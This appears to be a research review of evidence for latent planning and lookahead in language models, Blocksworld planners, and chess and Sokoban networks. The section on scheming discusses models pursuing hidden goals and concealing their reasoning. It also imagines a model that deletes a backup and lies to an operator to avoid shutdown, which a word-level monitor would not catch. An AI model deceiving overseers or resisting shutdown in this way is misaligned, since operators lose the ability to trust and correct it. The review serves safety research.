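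| Model | Rhymes changed by patching the last word | Rhymes changed by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

A probe can detect something about the rhyme at the newline in all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B depends on that information there. In this model, around layer 30, patching the last word of the first line stopped having much effect and patching the newline began to work. Five attention heads account for about 90 per cent of this transfer from the last word to the newline. The other models continued to depend on the last word. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the others is far too large to be sampling error.

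*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) also failed to find a rhyme plan at the newline in a set of open models, though all were much smaller than Haiku.

These patching results do not show whether the open models plan backwards. Ma and Rui recorded only the rhyme at the end of the second line, and their prompts already contained that line's first few words. A model could use the rhyme to choose every word of the second line even if it keeps the rhyme at the last word of the first line, or not use it until the end even if it copies it to the newline.

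### Planning in computer code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, study one small model, Gemma-2-2B, in more detail. They look for features that promote a specific later token. They call such a feature a planning feature if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. This definition does not require the words in between to suit the later one.

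Given Haiku's carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The researchers found no planning features. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. There, the model seemed to combine features for the rhyme sound with features for compulsion that had responded to "had to grab". Their method would not count a rhyme sound stored in advance as a plan, because a sound does not promote one specific word.

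They then examined 60 short programming problems that the model could solve, and the model sometimes appeared to plan. In one problem, it had to sort pairs of items by their second element. It wrote a comma after the name of the list and, eight tokens later, the "1" that makes Python sort by the second element. When the researchers suppressed a feature that promotes "1", the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, never wrote "1", and its program failed the test.

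Some of the examples are less convincing. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the researchers trace the plan for a "2" in the formula to the word "find" in the prompt. Problems in this collection typically begin "Write a function to find". If this one did, the model had not yet read what to find when it reached that word, so its hidden state there could not contain a plan for the formula. Suppressing the feature may instead have disturbed how the model read the problem.

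A better example comes from a problem about arranging digits to make the largest number. At a token just before the code begins, a feature deep in the network promotes "sort". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model no longer wrote "digits" next, never wrote "sort", and failed the problem. The model had processed the whole problem by that token, so it could have selected sorting as its method.

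### Why the studies disagree about backward planning

The four studies altered different things and had different tests for the words in between.

| Study | What the researchers altered | Test of the words in between | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Features for rhyme sounds | Do the new words make the new rhyme easier to reach, with the first line still present? | Little or no difference |
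| Maar and colleagues | The average hidden state for a rhyme group | Does the line lead back to its rhyme, with the first line removed? | Yes, more often than chance |
| Ma and Rui | The whole hidden state at a token | None | Not applicable |
| Nainani and colleagues | Features for one later token | Does any word in between change? | No |

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3, as did Maar and colleagues, so the choice of models doesn't explain their disagreement. The difference between their tests probably matters more. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line still strongly favoured the old rhyme while the steering strongly favoured the new one, so a weak contribution from the words in between would be hard to see. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering before the model supplied the last word, so only the words in between could suggest the rhyme. Their test was also easier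 to pass, because a line that prepares only slightly for its rhyme can still lead to that rhyme more often than chance.

Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that their automatic search misses many rhyme features, so they may also have left part of the model's plan for the original rhyme in place. An average hidden state includes whatever the model represents about the rhyme, whether or not anyone has identified a feature for it.

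But an average hidden state also carries other information, which could make the model appear to plan when it does not. Poems about birds often mention singing, so after a first line about a bird's wing, the second may lead to "sing" because of the topic, without any preparation for the rhyme. Steering helps by keeping the first line the same, but the average may also carry the topics of lines that end in "light" or "night". A mention of a golden glow in the second line could come from the topic as easily as from the rhyme.

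Ma and Rui's word pairs could avoid this problem, because words such as "fright" and "fear" mean almost the same thing but rhyme with different words. If researchers patched "fear" into the "fright" line, removed the first line and asked the model to complete what it had written, a return to the new rhyme would be much harder to attribute to topic. None of the four studies included this experiment.

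For now, the most likely explanation is that the larger open models prepare for a rhyme over the last few words of a line but seldom over the whole line. This would fit Hanna and Ameisen's features for phrases such as "in the night". It would also fit the two heads in Gemma2 9B, which attend to the end of the first line throughout the second but mostly influence word choice near the end of the second.

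### How far ahead, and does scale help?

How far ahead a model looks depends heavily on what it is writing. In Ma and Rui's tests on ordinary text, a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on token frequency. In their couplets, probes at the newline could often identify the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens later. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which reviews several related studies, likewise concludes that the amount of future information depends on the task and the distance.

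In Qwen-3, both forward and backward planning improve with model size, but forward planning develops sooner. Maar and colleagues also found stronger planning in larger models, but the point in the line where steering first changed the model's words varied much less with size. Larger models seem to use the rhyme more reliably, but the evidence that they start using it earlier in the line is weaker.

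The trend does not hold for every measure. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model Ma and Rui tested, makes almost no use of the newline. Their probes improved with scale even in families where patching the newline did nothing, so better decoding doesn't necessarily mean more planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) warns of a similar ambiguity when possible continuations can be decoded from a hidden state. The model may have worked out where each one leads, or it may only represent facts from which a decoder can reconstruct them.

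Training after the next-word phase also seems to affect planning, though not always in the same direction. Maar and colleagues found more planning in models trained to follow instructions. In Gemma-2-2B, Nainani and colleagues found that such training improved planning the model already did. But Hanna and Ameisen found that the base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-trained versions were much better at choosing "is".

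Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they run out of easier ways to reduce their loss. A model has to learn separately how an upcoming noun affects the article before it and how an upcoming rhyme affects a line of verse. It will learn the common and useful cases first, and a larger model can learn more of them.

### A longer reach is still a reach within the text

Suppose the trend continues, and a future model chooses the first word of a letter to suit the last word. If the letter is y and the model at position n is planning for the token k places ahead, its target is y_{n+k}. A larger model may plan further ahead, or for several tokens at once. However large k becomes, y_{n+k} is a token in the letter, not part of the letter's effect, f_w(y).

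Like the Haiku study, the experiments in open models did not vary w, the facts that determine a text's effects. The programming problems come closest to involving outcomes in the world, because the researchers ran the code. But the tests and the rules of Python stayed the same, so a model that aimed to pass the tests would have behaved like one that aimed to write correct code.

Looking further ahead would still matter if a model did aim at an outcome in the world. To persuade someone over several pages, a writer has to use the early paragraphs to prepare for the later ones, and a model that can look only three words ahead would do this badly. The trend with scale is therefore evidence that larger models are becoming better able to carry out long plans in text, but it does not show what those plans would be for.

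### From latent planning to scheming

Hanna and Ameisen relate their results to scheming. In earlier experiments, researchers induced models to work towards secret goals and discovered this by reading the models' written reasoning, which need not include latent planning. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they recommend monitoring this ability because it improves with model size. Nainani and colleagues similarly warn that hidden planning could let models pursue unintended goals or conceal their reasoning.

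A model's written reasoning can be an incomplete record of its planning. Even its choice of "an" depends on a noun it hasn't written yet. But the experiments measure planning towards a word, while scheming is planning for an outcome. Getting better at planning towards words implies getting better at scheming only if the two share some mechanisms.

The results so far give little reason to think that different kinds of planning share much of their mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 uses different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and that a model can have one without the other. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions. If planning for a rhyme does not carry over even to planning for an article, we should not assume that it carries over to planning for an outcome in the world. A more general mechanism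 could appear in larger models, so Hanna and Ameisen's recommendation is a sensible precaution.

They also point out that training could increase the pressure to plan. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words and receives a reward for the result, so a badly chosen early word can make it lose the reward. This would encourage planning, but what the model plans towards would depend on the reward. A program that rewards correct rhymes encourages planning towards text, while a reward that depends on what a reader does could encourage planning towards an outcome in the world.

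Weak planning towards words also does not show that a model can't scheme, because deception often requires no lookahead in the text. Suppose a model has deleted a backup, and when an operator asks whether it did, it answers "No" because the truth would lead the operator to shut it down. The model chose its answer for an effect in the world, but the answer is one word long, so a monitor that looked for representations of later words would not detect the deception.

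## Do Blocksworld probes find a plan for the blocks or a plan for the words?

When a model prepares for a rhyme, a text target easily explains why, because a rhyme is a property of a line of verse. Blocksworld looks harder to explain this way. In this old test problem from AI research, a planner has to rearrange piles of blocks on a table into a goal arrangement. If a language model represented both the current arrangement and the moves that lead to the goal, it might seem to be planning for an outcome in the world.

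*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports finding both kinds of information in two small language models. Its experiment comes closer to showing an outcome target than the work on rhymes does, but a target in the text would still explain all the results.

### Filling in the colours of a plan

In Blocksworld, a player may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. In one of the problems that Men and colleagues used, white starts on gray, gray on red and red on blue:

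| Start | Goal |
|---|---|
| (empty place) | white |
| black | gray on black |
| white on gray on red on blue | red on blue |
| green | green |

Gray has to go onto black, but white is on top of it. The shortest plan therefore moves white to the empty place on the table first, and then moves gray. Each move takes two steps, and the prompt supplies everything except the last word of each step:

1. pick up … (white)
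2. stack white on top of … (table)
3. pick up … (gray)
4. stack gray on top of … (black)

The prompt already specifies whether to pick up or stack, so the model only has to fill in the words in brackets.

Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on 567 such problems with their shortest plans. On the hardest test problems, which had six blocks and six steps, the models filled in every blank correctly 61 and 63 per cent of the time. The researchers then studied 400 problems that a model had solved. They used teacher forcing throughout, so when the model reached a blank, the prompt already contained the correct words for every earlier blank.

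The researchers trained probes on hidden states from the start list, the goal list and each step of the plan. One kind of probe predicted the current arrangement, meaning what was directly above and below each of the six blocks. The possible labels were the six colours, the table and "sky", which stands for nothing on top. The other kind predicted the words that fill the six blanks. They trained each kind on 320 problems and tested it on the other 80.

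### What the researchers found

The probes could read the current arrangement from the hidden states, though less well at the sixth step than at the second. They could also predict later moves. In Llama-2-7B, a probe on the hidden states at the first step predicted the sixth answer with an accuracy of 0.51, and accuracy rose as the model got closer to that answer. Men and colleagues conclude that the models store some of their future decisions, mostly for the next few steps.

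They then tested whether earlier steps affect later ones. They altered the attention mechanism to hide the colours in all the earlier steps, then made one step visible again and measured the change in the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In Vicuna-7B, showing only the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24, and showing only the third raised that of the correct fifth answer by 0.46. Men and colleagues argue that earlier decisions would not help a greedy model, which computes only the next step, in this way, so they take the gains as causal evidence of looking ahead.

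### Why a goal state is not yet an outcome in the world

Unlike a couplet, a Blocksworld prompt describes objects whose positions change as the plan proceeds, and it gives a goal for those positions. We could call the final arrangement the outcome f_w(y) of a plan y, and let U be 1 if this arrangement matches the goal and 0 otherwise. A model that fills in the blanks correctly then chooses the plan with the highest U(f_w(y)), as an outcome-directed system would.

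But the rules of Blocksworld are the same in every problem. Let s₀ be the arrangement in the start list, G the one in the goal list, and T(s₀, y) the arrangement that the rules give after the plan y. A correct plan is one that satisfies

T(s₀, y) = G.

Both s₀ and G are in the prompt, and T never changes. So whether the plan is correct depends only on the prompt and the plan, and anyone can check it on paper. If someone built the piles out of real blocks and glued the white block to the gray one, the written plan would still be correct.

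In this experiment, the model's words don't move any blocks, real or simulated. If the model fills the first blank with "green", the next line of the prompt still says that white goes on the table. A model trying to complete a correct plan would write the same word, "black", as a model trying to get gray onto black. An experimenter could try to distinguish the two in a different experiment by changing what the moves do.

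### A decoded arrangement is not a decoded plan

To plan for an arrangement of blocks, a system has to work out where the blocks would be after various moves and choose its moves accordingly. Knowing the arrangement is not enough, because a spectator who writes down where every block is after each move knows it without having a plan. Reaching the goal is not enough either, because someone can do that by reciting a memorized list of moves without knowing where any block is.

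Men and colleagues decoded where the blocks are now and which words will fill the later blanks. They did not train a probe at the first step to predict where the blocks would be after the fourth or sixth step. They also did not test whether the model uses the arrangement their probes decoded.

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes such a test on models that solve a puzzle cube. The researchers used probes to replace a model's representation of the cube with that of another cube, equally far from being solved. The two cubes had no good next move in common, so if the model then made a good move for the substituted cube, its choice must have depended on the representation. This happened more often in models explicitly trained to predict the state of the cube.

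Even this result would show only that the next move depends on the current state, which is also true of a greedy player who looks at the cube before each turn. To find lookahead, a researcher would have to overwrite the model's forecast of a later state and check whether an earlier move changed to suit the new forecast.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that the literature on probing doesn't always distinguish between the world and the data. The two are easy to confuse in Blocksworld because the data describe objects. When a probe finds "white is on the table", that is a fact about the story in the prompt.

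### Could the probe work out the sixth answer by itself?

An accuracy of 0.51 is far better than the roughly 0.14 expected from guessing at random among seven possible words. But a reader can work out much of the last step by comparing the start and goal lists. In the example above, "gray on black" is the only pair in the goal list that is missing from the start list, so the reader can fill in the last two blanks, "gray" and "black", without imagining any moves.

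A player can solve the whole example greedily, by moving any free block to its final place without looking ahead. White is free and belongs on the table, so the player puts it there. Gray is now free and belongs on black, so the player moves it there.

Problems with six steps are harder, but often not by much. Suppose the goal had red on gray and gray on black, with the other blocks alone on the table. The shortest plan moves white to the table, gray onto black and red onto gray. Red is at the top of the only new pile, so it has to move last, and the sixth answer is gray, the block beneath it. Other problems require more thought. If white had to be back on gray after gray moved, a player would have to set white aside temporarily, and comparing the two lists would not show that.

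Men and colleagues' choice of problems may make such shortcuts more useful. Every test problem has exactly one shortest plan, so the piles must fix the order of the moves, since swapping two moves would give a second shortest plan. The correct sixth answer is therefore a function of the two lists. Because attention in these models drew mainly on the goal list and on recent steps, the hidden states at the first step probably contain much of what a probe would need to approximate that function.

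Accuracy increases towards the sixth step for a similar reason. Once the prompt includes "pick up red", the next answer is usually whatever is under red in the goal list.

Measuring how much of the 0.51 comes from the lists requires a baseline, such as a predictor that receives the positions of the colours in the start and goal lists but no hidden states. Men and colleagues do not report such a predictor, a control task or a chance level. They found the same trends with linear probes and slightly more powerful ones, but both kinds could use information from the lists.

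With 80 test problems, a score of 0.51 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.11. It is also the highest score any of the probes reached, and picking the highest score tends to overstate how well a probe does.

In the 400 problems in the study, the model's answer is always correct, so a probe that predicts the correct answer also predicts the model's answer. Problems that the models got wrong would have helped to distinguish the two. If a model is about to write "green" where "gray" is correct, a probe that reads the model's planned answer should predict "green", while a probe that computes the solution from the lists should predict "gray".

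*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a more general difficulty with probes. Its experiments used text generated by an artificial grammar, and a separate small neural network was trained as the probe for each distance ahead. The probes' scores did not settle whether the model planned over long distances. The researchers preferred to measure the statistical dependence between compressed summaries of the model's hidden states.

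### Why an earlier step can help with a later one

A probe may find information the model never uses. The masking experiment avoids this problem because it measures the model's own answers, and the sixth answer improves when the second step becomes visible. But this doesn't show that the model already represented the sixth step when it chose the second.

The prompt gives only the starting and goal arrangements of the blocks. To track where the blocks are by the sixth step, the model has to use the earlier moves. A greedy model, which chooses each move based only on the current arrangement, would also need those moves and would do worse if they were hidden. It is therefore wrong to claim that earlier steps could not help a greedy model.

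Suppose a person takes over a half-finished puzzle from a friend who moved the blocks at random. The newcomer could use a list of the friend's moves to work out where the blocks are, but the list's usefulness would not show that the friend had planned for the newcomer's next move.

Under teacher forcing, the visible second step comes from the dataset. It matches the answer the model would have given, since the researchers chose problems that the model solved, but it would have helped just as much if the model had been unable to produce it. The gain of 0.24 therefore measures how useful the step is to read, not why the model would write it.

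A smaller concern is that the masking may not hide the earlier colours completely. Men and colleagues set the attention keys for those words to zero. A key is the vector that determines how strongly later positions attend to a word, and a key of zero gives the word a neutral score. Only a score of minus infinity would hide it completely.

Hanna and Ameisen's test for backward planning would suit Blocksworld better. A researcher would find a representation of the sixth answer at the first step, change it, and see whether the model picked up a different block first. If the new first move prepared for the new sixth move, the model would fully meet their definition of planning, but it would still be planning towards a word.

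### Reaching goals after training on aimless moves

A more recent study of larger models shows that goal-directed behaviour may be weak evidence about goals. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on whole plans for Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. These models wrote every step themselves, with no blanks to fill in.

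The researchers compared training plans from three sources. The first was a standard planning program that looks for short solutions. The second made two to five random legal moves and used the resulting arrangement as the goal. The third also moved at random but never returned to an earlier arrangement.

| Training plans | Goals reached with 3–5 blocks | Goals reached with 6 blocks | Plans where every legal next move outranks every illegal one |
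|---|---|---|---|
| Planning program | 100% | 59% | 9% |
| Random moves | 97% | 0% | 80% |
| Random moves without repeats | 99% | 53% | 36% |

The 97 per cent in the table is striking, because nothing in the training plans was trying to reach a goal. A simple argument explains it. The training text gives the start s₀ and the goal G before the moves a, and G is always the arrangement that the moves produced. So, for a perfect predictor of these texts,

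P(a | s₀, G) = 0 unless T(s₀, a) = G.

Such a predictor would always write moves that end at the goal, only because the moves in its training text always did. Earlier, we explained Haiku's rhymes by saying it had learned to predict poets who plan. Here, random moves with the destination written at the top were enough, so the model did not need an author with a plan to imitate.

The last column of the table fits the same explanation. Models that had learned from the planning program gave almost no probability to legal moves other than the one they were about to write. A model that predicts efficient plans well should give a low probability to legal moves that waste time, so the low scores are weak evidence of whether the model has learned which moves are legal. Emami and colleagues nevertheless count them as a failure to recover the rules.

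The probes used by Emami and colleagues suggest that the models represent which moves are legal. In all the models, linear probes distinguished legal from illegal moves almost perfectly from the middle layers onwards. Probes for the arrangement of the blocks had less even results. They detected whether the player was holding a block, but were poor at identifying which block was on which. Emami and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because most possible pairings of one block on another are absent from any given arrangement, which makes it harder to train a probe on them. If these results are right, however, a model can reach nearly all its goals without a clear linear record of where the blocks are.

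The results with six or more blocks show the opposite combination. A probe could still tell legal moves from illegal ones using the hidden states of the model trained on random moves, and with six blocks 72 per cent of that model's plans contained only legal moves. Yet the model never reached the goal, so the probe had found knowledge of the rules in a model that could no longer plan. The researchers did not alter any of these representations, so we don't know which of them the models used when they succeeded.

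### Changing the names but not the problem

Models may also do well at Blocksworld because its words are familiar. In ordinary text, people who pick something up are then holding it, and they can put it down again. A model can use such associations to write plausible moves without working out their effects from the stated rules.

PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld that removes this help by replacing the names of actions and relations with unrelated words. For instance, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block on another block "craves" it. The prompt still states the rules in full, and each solution is the same apart from the names.

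A plan solves a Blocksworld problem exactly when the renamed plan solves the renamed problem, so a program that searches through the possible moves will do equally well on both versions. In 2024, language models did worse on the renamed one. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. According to The Decoder, o1 solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones. The best earlier model solved 62.6 per cent of the ordinary problems, and such models failed almost all of the renamed ones.

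More recent models lose much less. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote new and far harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks, and replaced every name with a random string. Their latest results compare the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of an international competition in 2023. The table shows how many of 45 Blocksworld problems each one solved.

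| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 |

These companies have since released newer models, but the table already shows that a large drop is no longer inevitable. The small rise for Gemini 3 Pro is probably due to chance.

Random names may not disguise Blocksworld very well. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld from its structure, so it could have used what it had learned about the puzzle in training. Recognition doesn't explain all of its success, because in four other kinds of problem it never recognised the original and still solved only one to four fewer problems out of 45 after the renaming.

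Misleading names can harm a model's planning more than meaningless ones. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B the same 300 puzzles under 15 sets of names. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent, and was lowest when the new names suggested a different coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a language model to invent confusing names, which cut other models' planning success by over 70 per cent.

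### What a drop shows, and what it means if there is none

If a model does worse after a renaming, either the old names were helping it or the new ones are hindering it. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated this effect by scrambling more and more of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Success for Qwen 2.5-72B fell from 67.5 per cent with ordinary names to 40 per cent with all of them scrambled. The shortest solutions stayed the same length, so the problems had not become harder. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and illegal moves.

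Such a drop doesn't show that the model has only a text target, because a system whose goal was to get real blocks into place would also have to understand its instructions. People would probably make more mistakes too if "attack" meant "pick up".

If performance doesn't drop when the names change, the model can probably work out what the actions do from the rules in the prompt. Any system that plans for outcomes needs something like this ability. But renaming has no effect on Scorpion Maidu, which searches for a list of moves that satisfies the description in its input file, whether or not any real blocks exist. The renaming changes the words in the prompt but not the effects of the moves, so it varies x and not w.

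A high score on Blocksworld doesn't always require lookahead. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal piles from the bottom up. This method always works and moves each block at most twice. A player who follows it never has to consider how one move will affect a later one.

Gemini can do better than this recipe, at least on some problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro came close to the shortest possible plans, both in Blocksworld and in equivalent graph problems that don't mention blocks, even when the problems were so large that the conventional planners in the comparison failed. Finding such short plans probably requires the model to compare the effects of different moves.

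However, these models write long reasoning before they answer, and can try out moves in that text. We can therefore learn little from their scores about the latent planning that Men and colleagues were looking for in models that had to fill in each blank immediately.

### Inside a model that solves the renamed puzzle

Kharlapenko and colleagues also studied the hidden states of QwQ-32B while it reasoned about Mystery Blocksworld. The model solved 96 per cent of the ordinary puzzles. It solved about a third of those with the original set of misleading names, writing about 16,000 tokens of reasoning on average for these puzzles.

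For each action, the researchers averaged the hidden states wherever its name appeared in a stretch of the reasoning, then subtracted the average for all the actions to isolate what was particular to that action. One set of names used "attack" to mean "pick up". As the reasoning went on, the vector for "attack" became more similar to the vectors for the words that meant "pick up" under other sets of names. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the time the model usually moved from examining single actions to combining them into sequences.

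To test whether these vectors matter, the researchers averaged them over the different sets of names, which should remove most traces of the particular words. They then added the averaged vectors to hidden states early in the model's reasoning about other puzzles. From layer 20 onwards, this improved accuracy more than adding random vectors did. The gain was small on average but reached about 10 percentage points in some cases. In a second test, they replaced the hidden states for the action and relation names with averaged vectors. The model did better when each name got its own vector than when they shuffled the vectors among the names.

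This is better evidence than a probe alone could give, because changing the representation changed how well the model solved the puzzle. A control showed that even random vectors improved accuracy in the early layers, perhaps by disrupting the misleading associations of words such as "attack".

The model QwQ-32B was built from lacks the additional training in reasoning, but it formed similar representations when it read the same reasoning. Both models therefore seem able to learn a new meaning for "attack" from context, and the additional training mainly teaches QwQ-32B to write enough for this to happen.

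Kharlapenko and colleagues found a representation of what each action does, which is part of a model of how the blocks behave. A system needs such a model whether it is trying to write a correct plan or get blocks moved. The researchers did not look for representations of the goal or of future moves, so their causal evidence concerns the meaning of the actions and does not show how the language model chooses between them.

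## What does lookahead look like in networks trained to bring outcomes about?

In the Blocksworld experiments, the models' words didn't move any blocks. When a network plays a game, however, each move it chooses takes effect, and the network has to continue from the result. Researchers have looked inside such networks for signs of later moves, and some of their evidence is stronger than the evidence from language models.

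### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network takes a position as input and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass, so any lookahead has to happen within that pass. It is a transformer with a hidden state for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each token.

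The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate from h4. Sacrificing the knight makes sense only because of the rook's move, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the network relies on the third move when it chooses the first. They looked for small alterations to each position, such as an added piece, that changed Leela's answer a lot but the weaker network's very little. They then copied hidden states from the run on the altered position into the run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, replacing the state at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct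 first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single attention weight in this head to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Other heads attend along the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If a rook makes the third move, the rook heads could help the network work out what the rook would attack from its new square. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from that square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. Doing the same to the heads for other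 pieces made little difference.

A probe also predicted with 92 per cent accuracy where the third move would land, while the same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probing studies of language models left out this comparison with an untrained network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

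Leela's training limits how useful these results are for finding an outcome target. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from records of searches that an earlier network had guided, not from its own wins and losses. Training brought its move probabilities closer to the choices in those records, so it was learning to predict a system that planned to win, much as a language model may learn to predict a poet who plans a rhyme.

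### Plans for boxes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, and a single wrong push can make the level impossible to solve.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) study networks of the same design. These networks carry a hidden state from one step to the next and compute for several rounds before each move. The design includes no search program and no explicit model of the game.

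Both teams used reinforcement learning, which makes a network more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In the 2024 study, the network earned 1 point for placing a box on a target and 10 for completing the level. It lost 1 point for removing a box from a target and 0.1 points for every step.

Both teams trained linear probes on a network's hidden states to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the board itself. These did far worse, so the hidden-state probes were not just computing the pushes from the board. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In the 2024 study, a probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

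To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then altered its hidden states to represent the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used. When they altered the last layer, the player walked the long route in 99 per cent of cases, and in a second set of levels it pushed a box along the long route in 81 per cent. Random alterations of similar size produced the long route in 28 and 4 per cent of cases, respectively.

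Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of planned pushes in difficult standard levels, and the box moved in the new direction 49 per cent of the time. The change tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box. When they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5 per cent. Changing the player's planned path worked only 7 per cent of the time, perhaps partly because this path matters only when the player isn't pushing a box. The difference still suggests that the plan is mainly about where the boxes will go, which is a fact about the game and not just about the network's own output. The network outputs the player's moves, as a language model outputs words.

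The plans also improve with extra computation. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps at the start of a level, its hidden states became better predictors of its later actions. In the 2024 study, six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. In the levels that the network solved only with waiting steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

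The network in the 2024 study could not choose to wait, but it sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, losing 0.1 points per step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and when the researchers made it wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. So training had apparently led the network to take a small penalty in exchange for time to improve its plan.

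### A world that answers back

In Sokoban, the game's rules determine the new board after each push, and the reward depends on that board. If a is the sequence of moves, the reward is a function of f_w(a), the state those moves produce. In the rhyme experiments, by contrast, success depended only on the line the model wrote.

However, the rules of Sokoban are as fixed as those of Blocksworld, so a score g(x, a), where x is the starting board, could also account for this network's behaviour.

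Internal evidence makes it more plausible that the lookahead of a Sokoban network targets outcomes. Bush and colleagues found a forecast inside the network of where the boxes would go, changed it, and saw the network push the boxes somewhere else. They also give examples in which walls appear or disappear during a level and the network changes its plan. A new wall changes what a push will do, so these examples vary part of the link between the network's output and the outcome, although the wall also appears in the network's input.

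If the network has a target, it is a state of a simulated board. The board is a very small world, but it is outside the network's output, because the game has to move the boxes.

### Could learned heuristics produce the same signs?

Bush and colleagues designed their experiments to address the possibility that these networks have only learned a large collection of rules of thumb, such as "push a box towards the nearest free target". Such rules make the network's later moves predictable, so a probe might find those moves in the hidden states even if the network never predicts where they lead. Extra time might help only because it lets the network apply more of the rules.

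Changing the plan changed what the network did for many steps afterwards, which is evidence against the idea that the probes merely pick up a by-product of the rules. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) address this idea more fully in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by working out from the weights how one of these networks builds its plan.

They found groups of units, called channels, that each stand for movement in one direction. High activity at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The weights between these channels extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. For example, they extend a push to the right by activating the same channel one square further right. The weights therefore contain part of a model of what each push does. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase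 its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

When the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of these channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, while erasing the 37 channels that did not hold the plan lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 also enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level, which memorised responses to familiar boards would not explain.

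Together, these weights forecast where a box will go and revise the route when the forecast shows a problem, which is most of what a plan requires. Each weight could still be called a heuristic, since "keep going straight until something blocks the way" is a rule of thumb. There is weaker evidence that the network compares whole plans by how good their results would be. The 2024 study looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. It concludes, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and then select the best. The 2025 study found that stronger pieces of a path suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. This is a kind of choice, though a piece of a path could be strong for reasons other than the reward it leads to.

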